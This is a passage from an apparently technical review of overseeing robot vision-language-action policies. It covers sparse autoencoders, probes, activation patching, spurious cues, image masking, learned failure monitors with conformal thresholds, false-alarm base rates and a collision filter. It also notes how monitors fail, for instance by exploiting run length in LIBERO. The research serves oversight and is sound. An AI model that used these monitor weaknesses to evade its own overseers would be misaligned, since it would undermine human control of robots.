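Once a controller acts on a probe, an overseer needs a separate check on what the robot does. In the grasping experiment, the controller ensured that the observer's reading was in the target range after every correction, yet the robot still held the mug by its rim in 26% of runs. An overseer who watched only the corrected reading would have seen nothing wrong in any of those runs. Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that their method does not guarantee safety, and suggest combining it with filters that limit the robot's actions.

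### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

Observers need labelled examples of a quantity chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could in principle reveal features nobody thought to look for. But an SAE reconstructs activations only approximately, and in a robot each small error affects what the cameras show next.

To measure how much this matters, Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5, replaced the activations in one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the robot act in LIBERO. The table compares the share of variance the SAE reconstructed with the share of runs that succeeded.

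| Policy and layer | Variance reconstructed | Success, normal | Success, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 (last) | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

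An SAE can reconstruct 99.9% of the variance and still lose information that matters for the task, because large numbers contribute much more to variance than small ones. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. One swings between −100 and 100 and has little to do with the task, and the other is −1 when the can is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. An SAE that copies the large number and always sets the small one to zero reconstructs 99.99% of the variance but loses which side the can is on.

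Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to how OpenVLA outputs movements. The model picks the tokens for each movement one at a time, always taking the one with the highest score. A small error in the activations can change which token it picks, and each token influences the next. In most failed runs, the movements shrank to almost nothing. The camera image then stayed the same, so the policy kept producing the same tiny movements and the robot never recovered. Errors in early layers also have more layers to grow through, which would explain why only the last layer preserved some success.

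π0.5 generates continuous movements, so a small error in its activations produces a slightly different movement instead of a jump to another bin. Because the two policies differ in many other ways, this comparison alone can't prove the explanation. Grant and colleagues provide a closer one with OpenVLA-OFT, the variant of OpenVLA with continuous output. With SAE reconstructions it still succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 95% normally.

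However, continuous output does not protect a policy from every error. Grant and colleagues also trained SAEs on π0.5's activations averaged over the 50 movement steps of a chunk. These SAEs reconstructed over 95% of the variance, but the policy's success rate fell from 90% to 3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The same kind of SAE suited X-VLA better than one that treated each step separately, so developers can't assume that an SAE design that works for one robot policy will work for another.

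These failures matter less if researchers avoid replacing the activation altogether. Let z be the SAE's features for an activation h, and let z′ be the same list after an edit. Jin and colleagues calculate

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

where Dec is the SAE's decoder. If nobody edits a feature, the two decoded terms cancel and h passes through unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. This makes SAEs usable for experiments on OpenVLA. But a monitor that reads only the features still lacks the missing part. On one set of tasks, a classifier could tell successful from failed runs with 98% accuracy from OpenVLA's averaged activations, and with 79% from its averaged SAE features.

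### General and memorised features

Some features may work in many situations while others belong to particular demonstrations, and an overseer would want to know which kind a policy relies on. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues addressed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (2026). According to Jin and colleagues, Swann's team trained SAEs on π0.5 and classified each feature as general or memorised using statistics about when it is active. They then named features by comparing their activity with videos of the robot.

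*Beyond Task Success* (2026), a comparison of VLAs with robot models that predict future images, lists four such statistics from earlier work: the share of runs in which a feature is active, how many times it switches on, how long it stays on and how strongly it activates. By these measures, a feature that switches on briefly at every grasp, whatever the object, would look general, while one that stays on throughout a few similar runs would look memorised.

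Swann and colleagues also steered features on a physical robot. Grant and colleagues report that this changed which object π0.5 picked up when it had no instruction, and that Swann and colleagues found less evidence of memorisation when the training data were more varied. In Grant and colleagues' own tests, the override rate stayed at 100% when they increased the number of demonstrations tenfold without adding new tasks, so variety may matter more than quantity.

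The classification could help an overseer decide which features to examine more closely. It can't show whether a feature responds to an object or a place, though, because a feature tied to the soup's usual position would be active in every soup run and could easily be classified as general.

### Features that break the robot when removed

Jin and colleagues wanted to choose features without first looking at the SAE's own statistics. They reduced each of the gripper's paths to the fewest points that still describe it accurately when joined by straight lines. These points tend to mark moments such as a grasp or a release. They grouped similar moments within each task, using camera images, the robot's state and the elapsed time, then scored every feature by how sharply its activity changed at those moments.

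To test the features, they zeroed one at a time and measured success. For comparison, they did the same with the features that had the highest average activity and with randomly chosen active features.

| Where the feature was zeroed | No edit | Changes at key moments | Highest average activity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
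| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, features that changed at key moments mattered more than features that were merely active. In π0.5, no single feature in the vision-language part mattered much, but zeroing almost any highly ranked feature in the action expert left the robot unable to do the task.

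Such features probably take part in something that most tasks need, such as moving the arm steadily, rather than representing grasping or the target. In the action expert, rankings based on different criteria for importance all led to collapse, so the collapse does not support any one of them. Jin and colleagues also weakened features chosen for one task during a different task. Success fell by 24.0 percentage points on the task the features were chosen for and by 26.9 points on the other. For OpenVLA, the drops were 17.8 and 17.3 points.

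The researchers then compared SAE features with directions that need no SAE, applying changes of equal size to the last layer of the action expert. Success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the SAE feature, and to 79.5% with a direction from principal component analysis, a much older method that finds the directions in which data vary most. It fell to 89.0% with a random direction, chosen from a set because it best tracked the key moments. The SAE feature therefore did slightly more damage than the principal component direction, but the confidence intervals overlap. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a clear effect.

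Success rates are a crude measure because they miss changes in how a robot completes a task. When Jin and colleagues strengthened a feature in π0.5's action expert by half, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on one task and still succeeded in all 30 runs. A different feature added 7.2 centimetres on another task. The ranking had selected one of these features, but the other came from the random group. In a follow-up with new SAEs and new starting positions, the best feature added only 0.9 centimetres. A second feature made the robot lift a milk carton higher, but no more than a random feature did. Some features seem to adjust a robot's motion, but nobody has a reliable way to pick them.

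The top features also varied between SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds. When the researchers matched features by direction, at most two of the top five were the same. Zeroing the top features in each new SAE still caused large drops in success, so the policy's sensitivity is real even though the list of features is unstable. If an overseer's developer retrains the SAE, someone will have to identify and test the important features again.

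On a physical robot, the strength of an edit is itself a safety problem. In simulation, as edits to the action expert grew stronger, task success fell from nearly normal to nearly zero over a narrow range, and beyond that range the arm could become unstable. Jin and colleagues therefore used only a limited range of strengths in their physical tests with the coloured chips. Suppressing features in the last layer moved the gripper further from the colour named in the prompt, but the researchers could not reliably make it approach the other colour. With current methods, an overseer who sees a robot reaching for the wrong object has better reason to stop it than to edit a feature while the arm is moving.

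## Experiments that change the scene or the instruction

An overseer would rather know in advance which cues could mislead a robot than have to stop it when it is already reaching for the wrong object. Researchers can look for these cues without examining the network's internals, by changing one thing in the scene or the instruction and watching what the robot does. So far, these experiments have found the cues, and studies of activations have helped explain them.

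### The brake light

Most robot policies learn by imitation. They are trained to predict what a demonstrator did in each situation, whatever the demonstrator's reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving such a policy more information can therefore make it worse.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a driving example in which a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on recordings that show the dashboard can predict most of the braking from this light, so it learns to brake only when the light is on. But when the policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn when to brake from the road ahead.

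Testing the policy on more recordings wouldn't reveal the fault, and collecting more wouldn't fix it, because the light accompanies braking in those too. De Haan's team found the problem in several simulated control tasks and in realistic driving. They proposed to solve it by intervention, either letting the policy act or asking the expert what to do in chosen situations, to find out which inputs really matter.

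*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists later cases. A driving policy that receives its own speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and a policy that receives its recent history may repeat its last action. Some researchers blame these failures on covariate shift instead, in which the policy's own actions lead it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The problem is unsolved whichever explanation is right. Each case has needed its own fix or burdensome queries to an expert, and no fix has been shown to work on another case.

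### Changing one thing at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs while changing seven aspects of the LIBERO simulations one at a time. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for five of the VLAs.

| Model | Original | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
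| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

A drop in success doesn't prove that a policy relied on a spurious cue. Moving the camera changes how positions in the image relate to positions on the table, so a policy could recognise the soup can correctly and still reach to the wrong place. More specific tests are more informative. For five of the models, adding distracting objects lowered success only slightly, while moving the target lowered it a lot. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to almost zero, but three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs with only the wrist camera working. The wrist camera's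 image changes little when the room lighting changes, which may be why models with a wrist camera cope better with different lighting.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they told a robot to put the salad dressing in the basket but replaced the dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the robot grasped at the air where the dressing usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". Models that had succeeded in over 90% of ordinary runs fell to near zero when objects changed places, though the best result was 38%, by π0.5 on one group of tasks.

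Newer models have beaten some of these scores. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus for a new robot model, 2.1 points above π0.5. The new model still has difficulty with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects, and π0.5 still does badly when objects swap places.

### Why π0.5 reaches for the old position

A robot that returns to an object's old position could be responding to how the scene looks or to the object's name in the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs by keeping the scene from one task, asking for a different object in it, and recording where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the location from the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in its own training scenes, even though it was now somewhere else.

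The researchers found two spurious cues by changing only the input. They then examined attention inside π0.5 to see whether the model had located the object. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the words naming it to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention didn't follow the bottle.

To test whether the arm used this information, they cut two routes by which the instruction can affect movement. On one route, image tokens take in the object's name and the action tokens then read the image tokens, while on the other, the action tokens read the instruction directly. With the objects swapped, the unmodified π0.5 reached the right one in 29 of 200 runs, not counting places where another task could have sent the arm. Cutting the route through the image tokens reduced this to 0, and cutting the direct route raised it to 64. The policy was therefore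 already using the object's true position, but the direct route usually overrode it.

This is more than the input changes could show, and it led to a repair. Let v be the direction that the action expert computes at each step as it turns noise into movement. The researchers calculated how much each route contributes to it:

v_image = v − v(image route cut)

v_direct = v − v(direct route cut)

They then replaced v with

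v′ = v + a · v_image − v_direct

where a sets how much to strengthen the image route. For the image route they used a narrower cut here, which blocked only the main camera's tokens from reading the object names. On LIBERO-PRO's moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without any further training. Most runs still failed, and the method needs a policy that has located the object in the first place. In π0, neither cut led to a single correct reach.

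In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route cut. Someone who ran only this internal test, without moving the objects, would have wrongly concluded that the direct route hardly matters.

### "Stove" and "hot plate"

Policies can seem robust to new wording because they ignore the instruction. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested policies by giving them the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. On tasks from LIBERO's Object group, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the scene's original task in 96.0% of runs, while OpenVLA did so in 2.0%.

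By contrast, π0.5 succeeded in only 11.4% of runs on LIBERO's Goal group when the instruction was blank, according to *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026). All ten tasks in that group share one scene, so a robot that always did the same task would score 10%.

When a policy does use the instruction, a single word can greatly change how often it succeeds. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate on another task by 56 percentage points. For a version of π0 that its developers had trained on rephrased instructions, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 percentage points.

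Watts and Cui tested each phrase for π0.5 on 50 layouts. They compared 426 pairs of phrases without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, but a difference of 98 points can't be. On tasks in the policy's final round of training, 44% of the pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other tasks, which is about what chance would produce. They suggest that success on the trained tasks depends on memorised phrases. Deliberately convoluted wording cut success from 97% to 47% on trained tasks and made no measurable difference on the others, which supports this explanation.

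A language model turned results like these into written rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". Rewriting each instruction under these rules raised π0.5's success on trained tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%. This method requires no access to activations, but it doesn't explain why the original wording failed. The policy may not connect "hot plate" with the stove, or it may connect them but fail to carry out the movement.

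*Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (Kurihara and Sunamoto, 2026) tested this distinction in GR00T N1.7, a newer relative of the GR00T model in the replay experiments. The scene had one bowl on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet, and the instruction said which to pick up. With synonyms such as "sideboard" in place of "wooden cabinet", the robot approached the correct bowl in 223 of 250 runs, compared with 4 of 150 for made-up words. But it finished the task in only 67.6% of the runs with synonyms, against 100% with the original wording, so a low success rate doesn't show that a policy misunderstood the word. For the stove, "hotplate" was the only synonym that clearly lowered success, from 49 of 50 runs to 31.

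They used activation patching to trace how the choice of bowl passes through the network. A component called the connector links the vision-language part to the action generator. When they replaced the activations for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet" before the connector, or the reverse, the robot went to the other bowl in all 50 runs of each task. After the connector, the same edit changed the choice in 0 of 50 runs of one task and 1 of 50 of the other, because the information had spread across the landmark word, the other words and the image tokens. Replacing the activations for any two of these three groups changed the choice in at least 41 of 50 runs.

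Training only the connector on more varied landmark words repaired the cabinet task for synonyms that weren't in that training. Changing one word of the instruction before the connector sent the robot to the other bowl, so the policy does use the instruction. But here too an internal test was misleading: hiding every word of the instruction after the connector barely affected the stove task, which could suggest that the policy doesn't use it.

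### Masking parts of the image

Moving objects by hand tests one suspected cue at a time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, instead blurred random parts of the camera images and measured how π0.5's predicted movement changed. They compute the score as follows:

1. Record the movement a* that the policy predicts from the original image V.
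2. Divide the image into a grid of seven by seven cells and keep each cell with probability p. Blur the rest.
3. Record the new predicted movement aₖ, and repeat with N different masks.
4. Average the change in movement over the masks that blurred each part of the image.

If mₖᵢ is 1 when mask k keeps part i and 0 when it blurs it, the Interventional Significance Score (ISS) of part i is

ISSᵢ = [1 / (N(1 − p))] · Σₖ (1 − mₖᵢ) · ‖aₖ − a*‖²

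The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) then measures how much of the policy's sensitivity falls on things that shouldn't matter, such as wall colours and reflections. Let H be the highest-scoring parts of the image, up to a cutoff such as 10%, and let B be the parts that someone has labelled irrelevant:

NMR = |H ∩ B| / |H|, averaged over images

Suppose an image contains a soup can, the robot's gripper and a poster on the wall. With p = 0.5 and N = 4 masks, N(1 − p) = 2.

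| Blurred | Squared change in movement |
|---|---|
| Poster | 0.6 |
| Can | 0.2 |
| Gripper and poster | 0.8 |
| Can and gripper | 0.4 |

The poster's ISS is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7, the can's is (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 and the gripper's is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. The gripper scores twice as high as the can only because one of its masks also covered the poster. Zhang and colleagues used 100 masks, which averages out most of these chance overlaps. If the final map has five top-scoring patches and two of them lie on the poster, the NMR is 2/5 = 0.4.

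They fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59% of runs on the familiar tasks and 24% on the new ones. Across all 41 tasks, each run with five random seeds, the NMR had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so it accounted for about 59% of the variation in success rate.

This result is promising, but it doesn't show that the ratio can forecast failure in new conditions. The researchers tried five cutoffs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. They also compared tasks that differ in many ways. For example, smaller objects are harder to grasp, and they also leave more of the image to be counted as irrelevant. A better test would calculate the ratio for one task in familiar conditions, then check whether it predicts how much success falls when the background changes.

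The study also compared ISS with two measures from inside the vision encoder, the attention each patch received and the size of its activation. The researchers altered irrelevant parts of the image in three ways and checked whether larger changes in the maps came with larger changes in the predicted movement. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for activation size. ISS had an advantage because it is calculated from changes in movement. Still, an attention map alone would have given an overseer a poorer guide to which parts of the image affect the robot's movement.

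### What masking distorts

In the main experiments p was 0.3, so a typical mask blurred about 70% of the image. The policy never saw such images in training, so its movements may change because the whole picture looks strange. Masking changed the predicted movements about six times as much on new tasks as on familiar ones. Some of the link between NMR and failure may therefore exist because the policy reacts erratically to any disturbance in an unfamiliar task, not because it relies on a particular background cue.

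Blurring can also hide a cue's importance. A blurred red can is still a red patch in the same place, so a policy that relies on the can's color or position may hardly react. The grid is coarse, so a cell that covers the edge of the can may also cover some of the wall behind it.

The ratio can't detect every spurious cue, even if the masks work perfectly. It measures which parts of the image matter, so a policy that always reaches left because the soup always stood there could score well, as long as it uses the can and the table to guide its arm. It also doesn't test the words of the instruction, which misled π0.5 when the objects moved.

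Zhang and colleagues mention other limits. Squared changes in movement can mislead when a robot has several good ways to act, such as going round an obstacle on either side. Outside a simulator, someone has to label which parts of each image are irrelevant. The calculation takes 5.18 seconds per image, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so it is better suited to checks before deployment than to use on a running robot.

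### The worker and the excavator

Cues from ordinary training data can also cause false alarms in a safety system. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, asked two VLMs whether a worker on a construction site was close enough to an excavator to be in danger. Zhou made 355 sets of images, each with three versions of a photograph. An image editor placed the same worker near the excavator in one version and far from it in another, and the third version had no worker.

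The score in the table is the logit for "HAZARD" minus the logit for "SAFE", averaged over the pictures.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL score | Answered "HAZARD" | InternVL3.5 score | Answered "HAZARD" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 | 11% | 4.77 | 100% |
| Worker far away | 0.69 | 76% | 8.03 | 100% |
| Worker near | 1.31 | 85% | 9.06 | 100% |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, and moving that worker into the danger zone raised it by another 0.62. The worker's presence had 2.4 times the effect of the worker's position. The ratio for InternVL was 3.2, but that model answered "HAZARD" even without a worker, so an excavator and a question about danger were enough to produce that answer. These comparisons identify the cue using only the models' inputs and outputs.

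Zhou then used probes to test whether the models encoded where the worker was. In Qwen, linear probes detected the presence of a worker or an excavator almost perfectly. A probe for near versus far had an AUC of 0.82 on held-out scenes, compared with 0.68 for the model's own score. In InternVL, the probe's AUC was 0.91 and the model's was 0.63. This suggests that the models encode something about distance but give it too little weight in their answers.

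SAEs were less helpful. The best single feature for detecting a worker had an AUC of 0.857 and the best for an excavator had 0.826, but the best for near versus far had only 0.548, barely above chance. An overseer looking through the features would have found the worker and the excavator, which set off the false alarm, but not the distance information that should have prevented it.

Attempts to remove the fault by changing the models' internals mostly failed. Ablating attention heads or single neurons either had little effect or reduced correct warnings along with false ones, as raising the warning threshold would. Zhou had more success in Qwen by steering the activations towards "SAFE" only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. At a setting that caught 78% of the real hazards, the model correctly cleared 58% of the safe pictures, compared with 36% when Zhou only adjusted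 the threshold. Steering didn't change any of InternVL's answers.

The diagnosis is much less certain for real photographs. On 140 unedited pictures of a worker and an excavator, Qwen wrongly flagged 62 of the 70 safe scenes as dangerous. The probes still detected the objects, but the near-versus-far probe had an AUC of only 0.521. That probe may have learned something specific to the edited pictures, in which a single worker moved along one strip of ground. So the model might not encode distance in a usable form on a real site, and better spatial training might be the right remedy after all.

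### Which method finds a cue first

Researchers discovered each spurious cue in these studies by moving an object, removing a worker or rewording an instruction. When they examined the network's activations afterwards, they found no cues that these changes to the input had missed. The clearest exceptions come from other kinds of system, such as the CLIP neurons with offensive associations and the readable Pong agent that used its opponent's paddle as a cue.

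One reason is that the researchers were trying to explain failures they already knew about. Another is that a spurious cue often looks harmless when researchers examine only the model's internals. They would hope to find features for workers and excavators in a model that inspects construction sites. They can see that the model misuses those features only by testing it on a picture in which the worker and the excavator are far apart.

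Changing the input reveals only the cues that someone thinks to vary. Overseers could use SAE features to decide what to vary. If a feature for the wall poster was active every time a robot reached for the soup, an overseer could take the poster down and see whether the robot still found the can.

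## Tests of warning signals while a robot runs

Masking images is too slow to warn an overseer in time to stop a moving robot arm. Much recent work instead trains a failure monitor, a small network that reads the policy's activations at each step and scores how likely the run is to fail.

### How to build a failure monitor

*SAFE* (2025) gives the basic recipe. The researchers let OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST attempt a range of tasks, saved activations from each policy's last layer, and labelled every run a success or a failure. They then trained a small network g on the activations. In one version, if e_τ is the activation at step τ, the score at step t is

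s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

where σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the score up in failed runs and down in successful ones.

Each run is labeled only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong, but the labels are crude. If a robot carries a soup can correctly for 119 steps and drops it at step 120, training treats all 119 good steps as examples of failure. The training method in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one. It also treats the steepest rise in a failed run's score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

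A monitor can also score well by exploiting how the test is set up. LIBERO ends a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps would look perfect. SAFE removed this clue in its main comparison by scoring all runs of a task at the step where the shortest one ended.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold using successful runs that were not used in training. Suppose an overseer has 99 such runs and will accept false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The overseer takes the highest score from each run, sorts the 99 scores from low to high, and sets the threshold at the 95th. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of 100 places in that ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. With n runs and an accepted false alarm rate α,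 the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. It does not guarantee any detection rate, since a monitor that produced random numbers would have the same false-alarm rate.

SAFE and Hide-and-Seek use a threshold that changes during the run, because scores normally drift as a task proceeds. At each step, the threshold is the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin. For example, if successful runs average 0.20 at step 50 and the margin is 0.15, a score above 0.35 raises the alarm.

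### Results on new tasks

SAFE's physical test used π0-FAST on a Franka arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. The researchers held out three tasks at a time. The better version of the monitor had an AUC of 0.87 on familiar tasks but 0.64 on the held-out ones. In simulation, the average AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. The researchers suggest that failures in the physical tasks were too varied to produce a common pattern in the activations.

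False alarms also exceeded the chosen rate on three of the five benchmarks. The calibration runs came from familiar tasks and the test runs from new ones, so the threshold no longer met the assumption that both sets of runs are similar.

Park, Li and colleagues report better results for π0.5 on a different physical arm. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Their method scored 91.4% on held-out cube tasks and 97.2% on held-out kitchen tasks, compared with 79.7% and 87.8% for the better version of SAFE. It scored only 71.3% on held-out tasks from VLABench, a simulated benchmark. These figures are averages over settings that allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs.

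To measure lead time, SAFE's developers asked people to watch the failed runs and mark when they would have taken over. The monitor often raised its alarm before that point. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so these warnings must reflect the starting scene or the instruction rather than a mistake in progress. They could help an overseer decide whether to let a run begin, but they don't show that the monitor can notice a slipping grasp.

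### When failures are rare

Half of the runs in SAFE's physical test were failures. A robot in regular use should fail far less often, and this changes what an alarm means. Take a monitor that detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs, on a robot that fails once in 200 runs. In 10,000 runs there are 50 failures, and the monitor catches 45. There are also 9,950 successful runs, and it raises an alarm in about 498 of them. The probability that an alarm is real is

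P(failure | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.005) / (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.083

so about eleven out of twelve alarms are false. If half of all runs failed, the same monitor would be right in 95% of its alarms. The table shows how the answer depends on the false-alarm rate, with detection still at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 runs | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,493 | 3% |
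| 5% | 498 | 8% |
| 1% | 100 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 82% |

A monitor tuned like those in the Hide-and-Seek experiments would be near the top of this table. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. A warehouse robot can pause for two seconds 500 times with little disruption, but a person called 500 times for 45 real failures will probably stop responding.

One remedy is to let an alarm that needs little compute trigger a slower check. If a second monitor had the same error rates as the first and independent errors, 62% of the alarms confirmed by both would be real, and the pair would still catch about 40 of the 50 failures. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes such a system. A probe trained on successful runs reads the policy's intended grasp target.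 The system starts its more compute-intensive defences only when its lightweight monitors detect a violation, a mismatched target or uncertainty. In simulation, this made it up to 40% faster than a version that always ran those defences. However, a failure that the lightweight monitors miss never reaches the slower check.

### Confidence and hesitation

Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for a warning signal with a clearer meaning than a learned failure score. They trained probes on the activations of π0.5's action expert to read the direction of movement and the state of the gripper, then tested whether the probes' confidence predicted failure on LIBERO. The direction probes' confidence was the strongest signal. Summaries of attention to the image also helped, and the gripper probes were weaker. A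 control using probes trained on random labels showed that the signal depends on real information about direction. They summarised each signal over a run, so the ranking doesn't show how early a warning would come.

A policy with no clear direction in its activations may also hesitate visibly, and an overseer could detect that without reading the activations. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested monitors that use only the movement commands, on three fairly small robot policies in simulation. The table shows the AUC for predicting failure, from 100 runs each of VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy and 50 of ACT.

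| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerkiness | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Breaches of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

VQ-BeT picks movements from a learned list, so when it performs poorly it jumps between entries and the arm jerks. Diffusion Policy generates smooth movements even when they are wrong, and its successful runs tended to include larger, faster motions. A speed limit, which Gupta describes as the most common safety check in deployment code, therefore did little to predict failure. Gupta tested ACT on a different task from the other two, so the task may explain some of the difference in its results. Gupta did not test OpenVLA or π0.

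Counting reversals takes microseconds and needs no access to the model. None of these studies compared it with Yang and Mokalla's probe on the same runs, so it is unclear whether the probe adds anything beyond the count.

### Internal and external signals in the same test

SAFE does include such comparisons. One external method checks whether successive movement plans agree where they overlap, using either one or ten plans per step. Another generates ten plans and measures how much their gripper commands vary. The table shows the AUC on held-out tasks. SimplerEnv is a simulator built to resemble real robot recordings.

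| Monitor | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | π0-FAST, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, summed score | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Plan agreement, one plan | – | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Plan agreement, ten plans | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 | – |
| Gripper variation, ten plans | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 | – |

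The internal monitors clearly outperformed the external methods on SimplerEnv and the physical arm. With π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO, one external method did as well or slightly better, but it required generating ten plans, which slowed these policies by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. SAFE's calculation took less than a millisecond.

Park, Li and colleagues compared their internal monitor with an 8-billion-parameter VLM that received the camera images from OpenVLA's runs. The monitor reached 84.3% balanced accuracy and took 0.001 seconds per step, while the VLM reached 71.2% and took 2.343 seconds. The test probably understates what a tuned VLM could do, because this one had no training on the robot's failures and a whole run was classified as a failure if the VLM judged a single frame as failing.

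External monitors can also complement each other. In one set of tests in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the plan-agreement method detected 99% of erratic failures. With a VLM added, the combination detected all failures, erratic or otherwise, with false alarms at 13%. In one example, the VLM couldn't identify the lids of the box the robot was supposed to close, and it declared failure only after the time limit had passed, too late for a warning.

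### A filter that reads the robot's target

An alarm leaves the overseer to decide what to do, whereas a safety filter changes the movement command just enough to satisfy a rule, such as keeping the gripper away from obstacles. To apply that rule, the filter must identify the object the robot is supposed to touch. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified this target using one attention head in π0.5. They chose the head because, in four runs, it attended most strongly to the current target. Their filter tracks every movable object and removes the target from the list of obstacles. Unlike steering, it doesn't change the policy's activations.

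The filter surrounds the gripper and each obstacle with an ellipsoid. In the simplest case, where both are spheres, the gap h is the distance between their centres minus the two radii. The rule limits how fast the gap may shrink:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

Suppose the gap is 10 centimetres and γ is 0.2. The next movement must leave a gap of at least 8 centimetres, so if the policy commands a movement of 5 centimetres towards the obstacle, the filter shortens it to 2. If no allowed movement exists, the robot stops.

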